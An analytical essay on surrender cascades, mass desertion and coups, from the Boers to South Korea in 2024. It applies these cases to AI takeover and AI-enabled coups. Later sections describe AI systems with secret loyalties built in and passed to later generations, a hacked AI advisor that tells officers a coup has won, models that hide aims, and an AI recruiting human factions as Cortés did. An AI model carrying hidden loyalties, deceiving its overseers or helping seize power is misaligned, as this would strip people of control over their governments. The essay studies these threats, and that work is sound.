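The success of this kind of resistance depends on how much harm the attacker is willing to do, as the Boers discovered. Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would mean something close to genocide. American leaders wanted the North to stop supporting the war in the South, and they didn't think that was worth killing on such a scale. Stalin settled for part of Finland, although he may have wanted all of it. An attacker with limited aims can stop when going on is no longer worth it and still keep something. The Germans in Warsaw had no such reason to stop, since destroying the city had become one of their aims.

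Allies were decisive in several of these wars, but the form of help mattered. Stephan and Chenoweth found that, among campaigns facing government violence, open support from a foreign state more than tripled the chance of full success, while international sanctions had no measurable effect. States may prefer to back movements that are already winning, so the true effect of support could be smaller.

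Whether unarmed resistance succeeds depends most on whether the ruler needs the resisters. Strikes and boycotts helped end apartheid in South Africa because white-owned businesses needed black workers and customers, and many owners came to support the movement. People with less to withhold seem to do worse. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026), a study of ethnicity and protest, reports that nonviolent campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged ones, though excluded groups have done better with peaceful methods than with violence. The Athenians told the Melians that they would rather have them as subjects than destroy them, because subjects paid tribute, but the Melians had little to bargain with because Athens could replace them with 500 colonists.

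## When do armies and societies give in or fall apart?

Organised resistance often ends while most of its members could still fight. Their leaders may order them to stop, or they may stop one after another because each expects the others to. Someone who would hold a position with a hundred comrades may see no point in holding it alone, so a group can seem determined until shortly before it gives up.

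### How one person can change what a hundred do

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models decisions that depend on what other people do. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. In one example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

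If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, somebody still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

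If F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r, and r(t) is the share acting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when the share acting no longer changes. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) is 12, about four people in a hundred end up acting. If it is 13, nearly everybody does. The average person is equally willing in both crowds, but the more varied crowd has slightly more people at the eager end.

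The same arithmetic applies to soldiers deciding whether to desert. In a garrison of 100 with thresholds from 0 to 99, one soldier leaves unprompted, a second leaves because the first has, and so on until all 100 are gone. If the second soldier had waited for two others to leave, 99 would have stayed. The soldiers' average resolve is nearly the same in both cases, so measuring it beforehand would not show which would happen. Defiance can spread in the same way, since people also have thresholds for joining a strike or refusing an order.

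A gap in the thresholds does not reliably stop a riot from spreading. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the crowd with only one rioter, a second person breaking a window on a whim would be enough to start everyone rioting.

### How surrender spreads between battles

Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, examined whether surrender spreads from one battle to another, using 597 battles from 82 conflicts between 1939 and 2011. They reasoned that a soldier gains from fighting only if enough comrades fight too, and that news of recent surrenders suggests they may not. When past surrenders by the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher, measured on a logarithmic scale. The association was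 almost as strong for past surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy, at 0.24.

A simulation of an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War predicts about 69,000 Soviet prisoners if there have been no recent surrenders. After 300,000 recent surrenders, roughly as many as at Smolensk in 1941, it predicts about 297,000. Soldiers also surrendered more often when senior officers had recently done so, perhaps because the soldiers no longer believed threats to punish deserters.

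Heavy or lopsided losses in earlier battles didn't reliably predict surrender. Lehmann and Zhukov take this to mean that soldiers respond more to other soldiers surrendering than to the danger or the prospect of defeat. If so, scenarios in which people give in because the odds look hopeless may leave out the main cause. But Lehmann and Zhukov's estimates for past losses are imprecise, and several mass surrenders can follow one another without one causing the next. In 1941 the Germans encircled one Soviet army after another, and each may have surrendered because it had run out of food and ammunition. The data don't record what the soldiers had heard about earlier surrenders.

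Past surrenders made further surrenders more likely only when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which about 70% of enemies had. This fits the idea that surrender spreads when people expect to survive it, although ratification only roughly indicates what soldiers expected. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, yet about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity.

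### Armies that mistreat their own soldiers

In *Divided Armies* (2020), the political scientist Jason Lyall argues that soldiers fight badly for a state that mistreats their ethnic group. He told Mendez-Beck and Leaver, in *Q&A with Members*, that such soldiers have less reason to fight and trust soldiers from favoured groups less, but have closer ties with one another. Those ties would help desertion spread, because soldiers could find out, without being reported, who else was ready to leave.

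Lyall scores inequality in armies from 0 to 1, based on how the state treated its soldiers' ethnic groups before the war. An army with 40% of its soldiers from violently repressed groups and the rest from groups with full citizenship scores 0.4. His data cover 250 conventional wars since 1800. He reports in Majalla's *The Strongest Military Is an Inclusive One* that unequal armies had a 75% chance of suffering more casualties than they inflicted, compared with 25% for more equal ones. Mass desertion was nearly inevitable in the most unequal armies and fairly rare in diverse armies that treated soldiers equally.

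One of his examples is the Mahdist state in Sudan, whose founder united many tribes and drove out the Egyptians. His successor turned on several of those tribes but kept conscripting their men, and the army's inequality score rose from 0.01 to 0.67. Many deserted or changed sides before an Anglo-Egyptian force crushed the rest at Omdurman in 1898. In *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), Kristen Harkness points out that the enemy had changed too. The earlier army had also lost badly when it fought British rather than Egyptian troops. Her objection weakens the case that inequality caused the defeat more than the case that it caused the desertions.

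Equal treatment doesn't guarantee that an army will hold together. More than a fifth of the armies in the most equal quarter of Lyall's data still suffered mass desertion. In the same roundtable, Alexander Downes notes that the French army of 1940 scored 0.04 on Lyall's inequality measure, making it slightly more equal than Germany's, which scored 0.075.

### Denmark and France in 1940

Denmark surrendered while most of its army could still fight. German troops crossed the border before dawn on 9 April 1940, and others landed in Copenhagen harbour, near the royal palace. Denmark had about 15,000 soldiers, and no ally could reach them in time. Germany promised to respect the country's independence if it didn't resist, and sent bombers low over the capital. The army's commander, General William Prior, wanted to fight on, but the king and his ministers overruled him. The shooting stopped within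 hours, after about sixteen Danish servicemen died.

This was coercion of the kind Schelling described. Germany mainly wanted a route to Norway, and it had reason to keep at least part of its promise because a cooperative Denmark needed few occupying troops and sold Germany food. But resistance returned in the summer of 1943, when strikes and sabotage spread. Germany demanded the death penalty for saboteurs, and the Danish government refused and stopped functioning. That autumn, Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden. Germany invaded Norway on the same day as Denmark, but Norway had more room to retreat and some British and French help. It fought for two months, and its government went into exile.

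In France, parts of the army collapsed before the government capitulated. On 13 May 1940, a rumour spread among French troops near Sedan that German tanks were already behind them. No tank had yet crossed the river Meuse, but gunners abandoned their positions and much of an infantry division fled. The French supreme commander could do little to stop such a panic because his headquarters had no radio. Other French units fought hard, and more than 50,000 French soldiers died in the six-week campaign. Downes cites research that attributes the army's poor cohesion to hostility between France's left and right. But Germany had also surprised the French by sending its tanks through the Ardennes forest, which might have broken a more united army too.

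By mid-June the army in France was beaten, but the state still had a powerful navy and an empire in Africa. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted the army to lay down its arms while the government continued the war from abroad, as the Dutch government had done. General Maxime Weygand, the new supreme commander, thought this would dishonour the army and insisted on an armistice between governments. Reynaud resigned on 16 June. The next day his successor, Marshal Philippe Pétain, announced on the radio that the fighting must stop, although France did not sign an armistice until 22 June. Many soldiers took his words as permission to give up, and the Germans captured a large share of their nearly two million prisoners after the broadcast.

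The armistice left France an unoccupied zone, its colonies and its fleet. Leaders who expected Britain to give in within weeks found these terms more attractive than they would have if they had foreseen a long war, which made it easier for them to stop fighting.

### Afghanistan in August 2021

In the summer of 2021, the Afghan government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times the usual estimates of Taliban strength. The real number was lower, because corrupt officers collected pay for soldiers who didn't exist. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. Roughly 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died over the previous twenty years, so a lack of courage is a poor explanation for the collapse.

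The Afghan army's isolation began long before August 2021. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. American air strikes became rarer, and in 2021 the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left. Remote outposts ran short of food and ammunition. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction later concluded that the American decision to withdraw was the single most important cause of the army's collapse.

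The Taliban offered soldiers and local officials money or safe passage, often using village elders as go-betweens. Each deal made the next one easier. Soldiers who had depended on neighbouring garrisons for supplies and reinforcements had less reason to hold out once those garrisons had gone home, and they could see that the Taliban had let the others leave alive. Some commando units fought until they ran out of ammunition, but their resolve couldn't make up for the loss of the garrisons around them. Before the collapse, Lyall had also warned in Majalla that ethnic abuses were driving soldiers to desert.

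Afghan President Ashraf Ghani replaced his army chief four days before Kabul fell, then fled the country. The state collapsed through hundreds of small surrenders, each of which may have made sense to the people who agreed to it. No central authority ordered the army to surrender.

Days before Kabul fell in August 2021, American intelligence officials reportedly thought the Taliban might take it within 90 days. Six months later, American officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly, but it held. One would expect errors in both directions if the outcome depends on details of people's thresholds for giving up that no intelligence service can observe.

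### Bombing and Japan's surrender in 1945

The political scientist Robert Pape asked when bombing makes a government give in. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he examined more than thirty air campaigns and distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians, from denial, which convinces a government that its military strategy can't work. In his model, a government compares the benefits of resisting (B) with the costs (C), each multiplied by its probability. It concedes when

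B × p(B) < C × p(C).

Punishment raises the expected costs of fighting on, while denial lowers the chance of gaining anything by it. Pape found that conventional punishment seldom works, because governments accept heavy civilian losses for aims they consider vital and people under bombing tend to blame the attacker. Denial succeeds more often, because when there is almost no chance of gaining anything, even modest costs make resistance a bad choice. Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested the theory statistically and also found that governments conceded more often when their armed forces were vulnerable, but not when their civilians were.

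Pape made an exception for nuclear weapons, which can threaten more harm than any population would bear. The disease in Clymer's story, which is expected to kill half the world's population, is closer to a nuclear attack than to the bombing of London. Pape's findings about conventional bombing are therefore weak evidence that people would defy such a threat.

Japan is his most disputed case. American bombers burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities in 1945. One raid on Tokyo in March killed perhaps 100,000 people, yet Japan fought on for five more months. Its leaders planned to inflict such heavy losses on an invading army that the United States would offer better terms. They also hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would mediate. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria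 the next day, the same day the United States dropped a second atomic bomb on Nagasaki.

Pape argues that the naval blockade and the Soviet attack convinced Japan's army it couldn't hold the home islands. He also argues that Japan would have surrendered at about the same time without the atomic bombs. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives most weight to the Soviet declaration of war too, partly because it ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation. Another historian, Sadao Asada, gives more weight to the bombs, which let the army's leaders blame the defeat on enemy science. Emperor Hirohito's statements can support either view. He mentioned a cruel new bomb in his broadcast to the public, but two days later his message to the armed forces mentioned the Soviet attack instead. The effects of the bombings and the Soviet declaration of war are very hard to separate because they all came within four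 days.

Very few people took part in Japan's decision to surrender in 1945. Even after Nagasaki, the six men who directed the war were split three to three over what conditions to demand, so Emperor Hirohito chose. The American reply to Japan's surrender offer didn't rule out his remaining emperor, which gave his government a reason to surrender. Some officers killed a general and occupied the palace grounds to stop the surrender, but the war minister didn't support them and the revolt failed by morning. Millions of soldiers then obeyed the emperor, including large undefeated forces overseas. Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant in the Philippines, held out until 1974, when his former commander flew there to relieve him of duty.

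Many civilians had lost heart much earlier. When the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed Japanese civilians after the war, 64% said that they had felt unable to go on at some point before the surrender, most often because of air attacks. Some may have said what they thought the occupiers wanted to hear. If the figure is roughly right, bombing broke most civilians' resolve but didn't end the war, because they had no say in when it ended. Scenario writers need to consider whose resolve matters as well as how strong it is.

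### The Spanish conquests

The sixteenth-century conquests of Mexico and Peru are popular precedents for AI takeover because a few hundred foreigners brought down empires of millions. Shulman cited the defeat of the Aztecs as an example of conquest by coalition. Kokotajlo's 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, used these cases to argue that an AI starting in a laboratory would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He argued that the Spaniards had useful but far from godlike technology and won battles one at a time. In his account, conquest is a cascade in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, because people obey whichever claimant to power they expect others to obey.

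Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him before they joined him. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, that November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive. The following June the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés came back with reinforcements and a much larger coalition, and took the city in August 1521 after a siege of almost three months. According to a comment on Kokotajlo's talk, local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. If the roughly 900 Spaniards at the siege were the other 2%, the whole army numbered about 45,000.

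In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who was winning a civil war against his brother. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity while he gathered a ransom, and his armies didn't attack. Peoples who resented Inca rule later fought alongside the Spaniards. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes that a superior AI would similarly need to capture only "a few critical levers of power". That argument has a limit, because the Aztecs in Mexico replaced their captive ruler and fought on.

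In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues against the idea that a handful of Europeans defeated whole civilisations. The Spaniards met many rival groups, some of which sought them out as allies in their own wars. Restall gives most weight to this disunity and to disease, followed by steel swords. Camilla Townsend, another historian, thinks the technological gap mattered more than such accounts suggest. The two views are partly compatible, because swords, armour and horses may have made the Spaniards useful allies even though local people did most of the fighting.

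Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had fled. It killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, so it helps to explain why the later siege succeeded but not how Cortés first entered the city. It also killed many of Cortés's allies. In Peru, an epidemic before the Spanish conquest may have killed the Inca ruler whose death set off the civil war. Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, did not benefit from disease in this way, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with these diseases for centuries. But Albuquerque seized ports such as Goa and Malacca rather than large inland empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. Disease makes the American cases weaker evidence that an AI could take over through diplomacy and better weapons, but it doesn't weaken them as evidence about an AI that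 started a pandemic.

When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that about six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Others met people who beat them. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for more than three centuries. The last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Neither people had a single ruler whose capture could have given the Spanish control of everyone, and many Mapuche learned to fight on horseback themselves. Even in Peru, an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

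The conquests therefore support only the narrower claim that a small force with better technology can defeat a centralised empire if many of the empire's subjects resent it and see it as a greater danger than the newcomers. Joining Cortés wasn't simply a mistake for the Tlaxcalans, who kept privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples lost, but it helped create a power they couldn't remove. An AI recruiting human factions might benefit from the same kind of short-sightedness.

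### The conditions that recur

| Case | Outside help | Command | Separate deals | How organised resistance ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1940 | None in time | Intact | None | King and ministers ordered it to stop |
| France, 1940 | British army leaving | Broken at the front, leaders divided | None of importance | Partial collapse, then an armistice |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | American support withdrawn | President fled | Many | Collapse |
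| Japan, 1945 | Hope of Soviet mediation gone | Intact | None | Emperor ordered it to stop |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Most subject cities lost | One ruler captured, the next dead of smallpox | Many | Siege and conquest |

Isolation is the one condition present in all five cases. It reduces both people's capacity and their hope, because nobody is coming to relieve them. But these are all cases where resistance ended, so they can't show how often isolated people keep fighting.

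Breaking a country's chain of command makes collapse more likely but surrender harder. Denmark and Japan could stop fighting almost at once because their chains of command worked. An attacker who wants a country to surrender therefore has a reason to leave its leaders in place and put pressure on them. Cutting the leaders off from their forces makes sense only if the attacker is content for the country to fall apart.

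An attacker that makes separate deals with individual groups doesn't need terms that a whole people would accept. Most Afghan garrisons might have preferred that everyone hold out, but none could count on the next one to refuse the Taliban's offer. An attacker can easily keep the promises in these deals for a while, and each one it keeps makes the next more believable.

Even a false belief that others are giving up can do damage, as the rumour about tanks near Sedan did. On 13 June 1940, Weygand told the French cabinet that Communists had seized power in Paris, which, if true, would have been a strong argument for ending the war quickly. The interior minister, Georges Mandel, telephoned the Paris police chief, who said the city was calm.

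## What has stopped coups, and would it stop one carried out with AI?

Whether a coup succeeds also depends on what people expect others to do. The plotters usually command only a small part of the army, and they win if the rest joins them or stays out of the way. When enough soldiers, officials or workers refuse, an attempt can fail within days or even hours. A usurper who could replace those people with AI would have much less to fear from their refusal.

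### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that definition, 227 of 457 attempts (49.7%) succeeded. By 2024 there had been 491 attempts and, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, 245 successes. Attempts have become rarer since the Cold War, according to Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful*. Success rates also differ greatly between countries, with nine of 13 attempts succeeding in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. Only 2.6% of the attempts up to 2010 took place in Europe, so we can learn little from the data about rich democracies.

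The 50% success rate excludes plots that the police broke up before anyone acted. Powell and Thyne leave these out because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them. Someone who has only begun to plot therefore has a less than 50% chance of succeeding.

Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, explains the figure by the plotters' own choice of moment. They wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. Suppose success is worth G to a plotter and failure costs L. Moving makes sense once the probability of success, p, satisfies

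pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L).

If the gain from success (G) equals the loss from failure (L), plotters act when their chance of success passes one half. If AI halved the loss from failure, perhaps by making it hard to trace a plot to the people behind it, they would act once that chance passed one in three. More people would try, and a larger share of them would fail. If AI instead made coups easier to carry out, plotters might act sooner and more often, still at about even odds. So a steady or falling success rate would not show that the danger had stayed the same.

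Powell and Thyne also leave out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the constitution doesn't allow. They removed 52 while building their dataset. A president who uses AI to cancel an election would be attempting a self-coup, so the standard success rate doesn't cover one of the cases people worry about most.

### Backing the likely winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. As War on the Rocks recounts, most told him that they had joined the side more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with it. Officers have reasons to remember it that way, since it is safer to say they had no choice than to admit sympathy for a coup. But Singh also examined all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and concluded that neither the stronger force nor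 the more popular cause reliably wins.

He instead treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* identifies his version as the "battle of the sexes", in which the players prefer different sides but both would hate to be divided.

Suppose two commanders must each decide whether to join a coup. One is loyal to the government and the other sympathises with the plotters. If both join, the sympathiser gets a payoff of 3 and the loyalist gets 2. If both back the government, the loyalist gets 3 and the sympathiser gets 2. If they split, they have to fight each other and both get 0. Each thinks the other will join with probability q. The loyalist joins if 2q > 3(1 − q), which means q above 60%. The sympathiser joins if 3q > 2(1 − q), which means q above 40%. A broadcast that persuades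 both commanders that q is 70% therefore leads even the loyalist to join. If both think q is 30%, even the sympathiser backs the government.

Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined the coup. This tactic helps explain why plotters seize radio stations early. It also helps explain why high-ranking plotters succeed more often, since they can summon other commanders and issue orders that look routine. The tactic also fits with coups rarely being bloody.

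A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* cites the 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Its third example, the overthrow of Gabon's president by about 150 soldiers in the 1960s, is weaker because French paratroopers restored him within days, so the coup fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test.

### Berlin, Algiers, Moscow and Seoul

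On 13 March 1920, in what became the Kapp Putsch, a brigade of several thousand right-wing soldiers marched into Berlin to replace the elected government with one led by Wolfgang Kapp, a former official. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the army in the capital, backed them. The defence minister asked his generals to stop the brigade. Almost all refused, including Hans von Seeckt, who did not want German troops firing on one another. This first refusal helped the plotters, and the ministers had to flee.

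The refusals that hurt Kapp came from civilians. The Social Democrats and trade unions called a general strike, and millions stopped work. Berlin lost its trains, newspapers and most of its electricity. Many senior civil servants wouldn't take Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't pay out money on his signature. He gave up on 17 March, after four days. If the generals had obeyed the minister, they might have stopped him on the first night, or split the army. With obedient clerks and workers, Kapp could have paid his men and waited for hesitant commanders elsewhere to recognise him. Historians still argue over how much the strike achieved, because few of those commanders had ever committed themselves to him.

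In Algiers, soldiers did more of the resisting. On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers seized the city for four retired or dismissed French generals, who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Most of the several hundred thousand French soldiers there were conscripts, and many owned transistor radios. On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle forbade them in a broadcast to carry out the generals' orders. Some conscripts disobeyed openly, while others delayed messages or disabled vehicles. Pilots flew many of the transport planes to France, out of the plotters' reach. The coup was over by 26 April. If the pilots and conscripts had obeyed the generals, the plotters could have sent paratroopers to Paris, where the government had few reliable troops, or at least prolonged the war in Algeria.

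The speech worked partly because everyone in a barracks heard it at once. Each conscript learned what de Gaulle wanted and knew that the men around him had learned it too. De Gaulle was doing what Singh calls making a fact, as coup plotters try to do.

In August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Together they controlled nearly all of the country's military and security forces. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow on 19 August. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh thinks the attempt failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. That may overstate their unity, because the head of the air force soon urged the defence minister to withdraw. The plotters also did a poor job of convincing people they would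 win. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and that evening the state television news showed him standing on a tank and denouncing them.

Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin had his headquarters. On the night of 20 August, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm it, and army commanders stalled instead of supporting the assault as planned. The defence minister ordered the troops out the next day. If the unit had obeyed, it could probably have taken the building, though a great many people would have died. The plotters would then have held Moscow without a rival government there. Whether the rest of the country would have accepted them is much less certain.

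South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a military decree banned political activity. Under the constitution, he had to lift martial law if a majority of the 300-member National Assembly demanded it, so 151 members had to get into the building and vote. Some climbed over fences. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and citizens stood in the way of soldiers, who moved slowly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break in and drag the members out, and that he didn't pass the order on. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had declined to help arrest politicians. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. If the soldiers had removed 40 of them before the vote, the Assembly could not have passed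 the motion, and Yoon would have had at least the next morning to arrest his opponents.

In all four attempts, the people who refused had time to find out what was happening and could see or hear that others were refusing. The delays they caused persuaded more people that the coup would fail.

### The German parliament's vote in 1933

Adolf Hitler got what Kapp had wanted without having to defeat a strike or persuade the army to march. He was already chancellor when the German parliament passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933. The act let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution.

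The Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes. After a fire in the parliament building, the government had used an emergency decree to suspend civil liberties and arrest thousands of Communists. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend the vote, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing, many of them in custody or abroad. Nazi stormtroopers filled the corridors of the opera house where the parliament met. The 94 remaining Social Democrats all voted against, and 444 deputies voted in favour. Hitler's Nazis and their nationalist partners had 340 seats, 19 short of the 359 votes they needed. The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties supplied the rest. Many Centre deputies believed Hitler's promises to respect the churches and the courts, or feared worse if they refused. By mid-July, the Nazi party was the only legal party.

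The Reichstag's refusal to pass the Enabling Act might not have stopped Hitler, who already controlled the police in most of the country and had hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers. But he would have had to break the law openly, and judges, officials and generals would have had to decide whether to obey orders they could recognise as illegal. The act spared them that decision. A president today could spare officials the same decision by first getting a frightened or grateful legislature to approve AI systems that answer to the presidency. The instructions given to those systems would then be lawful too.

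### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025. Kapp failed because he depended on helpers, and the report describes three ways AI could remove that dependence and give one person the means to take over a state. It assumes AI well beyond today's, better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

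#### AI that is loyal to one leader

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that puts the leader's orders first. This would remove the safeguard that worked in Algiers, Moscow and Seoul, where people declined to carry out orders. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* likewise warns that military AI might lack soldiers' willingness to mutiny against unlawful orders.

Military AI systems could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they went into service. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robots in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. A head of state can make a respectable argument for this obedience, as the formal commander-in-chief. The systems may also have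 less information about current events than a soldier with a phone, which would make it easier to mislead them with a false story or a legal pretext that no human officer would take seriously.

In terms of Singh's theory, AI could give plotters another advantage. Plotters have always had to guess who would join them, because sounding out a colonel risks arrest. Davidson and his colleagues note that a leader who could reliably assess in advance which AI systems would go along would run a much smaller risk. The leader would no longer be playing a coordination game with those forces. After the coup, AI workers could also replace strikers, and eventually the people who helped the new ruler take power.

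#### Secret loyalties

AI might instead appear to serve the state while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most of the company's research, its chief executive could order one generation of systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and governments and armies could eventually buy systems that had inherited it. Each stage would need fewer human engineers who might object.

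Secret disloyalty in AI systems defeats vetting and stops defenders from knowing which forces they have. When de Gaulle appealed to his army, he could be fairly confident that most conscripts had no wish to serve the generals. A government with secretly disloyal robots would count them as its own until they acted against it. Secret disloyalty also gives a way to seize power to people outside the state, whom Powell and Thyne's definition of coup plotters excludes.

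Developers have shown in experiments that a model can hide an aim until it gets a chance to act on it, but these demonstrations were crude and easy to detect. According to the report, detection may improve as fast as concealment, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the training data and the model's inner workings. The scheme also depends on nobody noticing the first disloyal generation. That generation is the hardest to create because other systems and the remaining human staff might report it.

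#### Exclusive access to powerful AI

If a few people had far better AI than everybody else, they might be able to stage a coup even if the army bought none of it. In the past, raising a private army took thousands of people and a lot of time, and the state could see it coming. Forethought imagines AI designing weapons and running factories with no human staff who might reveal the plan. Or the group could hack into military systems that the state already uses.

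The gap might open quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software advances alone would deliver three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A company with a four-month lead could then be far ahead of its rivals. The report also estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation such a system would need.

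In Capozza's model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the target, and extra people add nothing. A billion copies of an AI that can only write reports would be no better placed to seize a parliament than a large crowd. The copies would become dangerous if they could turn their work into weapons, or if commanders depended on their advice.

In Forethought's scenario for a military coup, most officers consult the same AI system. A handful of generals hack it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already a fact. Nobody would have to seize a radio station, and an officer who wanted to check the story might ask the same system. Telephoning someone on the spot, as Mandel did when he called the Paris police chief in 1940, would still work as long as there was a trustworthy person to answer.

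Hadshar, speaking to 80,000 Hours, expects much of the danger to build up without any such dramatic night. Government employees who might oppose a leader could lose their jobs to AI well before the leader does anything illegal. Companies could turn public opinion against their opponents and buy off others. Elections might continue while a small group decided everything important. Hadshar argues that people's labour gives them leverage nobody can seize, but that AI could make that leverage worthless. People would then be much less able to strike, and would have no obvious day on which to do it.

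### Putting numbers on it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. That assumes superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, so that AI does what its controllers intend. Neither assumption is certain. Someone who gave each a 70% chance of holding would count 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 11%, towards their overall estimate, then add the risk of power grabs with badly aligned AI.

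The author based these figures on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Past events can't test them, since nobody has had superintelligence to misuse. They are mainly useful for showing which dangers the author thinks are larger, and why.

Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In the likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's government could notice the threat and block it.

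That reason holds only if the government notices the threat in time. *AI-enabled coups* expresses less confidence about this. Competition lawsuits take years, American law allows some monopolies, and executives can hide their growth behind subsidiaries and allies. A secret loyalty would be even harder for officials to detect. But a government can act against a company that worries it without proof of a plot. It can refuse to buy the company's systems or take them over in an emergency, and its leaders have strong reasons to protect their own power.

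The figure for heads of government is higher because of the same self-interest. Presidents have no reason to stop a company that is helping them, and an alliance would remove the strongest obstacle to a company acting alone. An autocrat who already controls the army faces even less resistance. The refusals in Algiers and Moscow saved governments from rebels, but the autocratic route starts with someone who already holds power in their own country.

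### What partial automation leaves in place

Forethought expects armies and governments to automate gradually, and argues that a coup would not require a fully automated army. A few loyal battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. AI could replace those battalions, but while automation is partial, people would still make up the rest of the army. How well they protect against a coup depends on which jobs machines have taken over, as the four failed attempts show.

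| Attempt | Whose refusal mattered | Time until it failed | What the leaders would have had to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp, 1920 | Strikers, civil servants, central bank | Four days | Power, transport and government offices |
| Algiers, 1961 | Conscripts and pilots | Four days | Much of an army and its transport planes |
| Moscow, 1991 | Special forces and some army commanders | Three days | One assault force |
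| Seoul, 2024 | Two or three senior officials, slow soldiers | Under seven hours | A few hundred troops |

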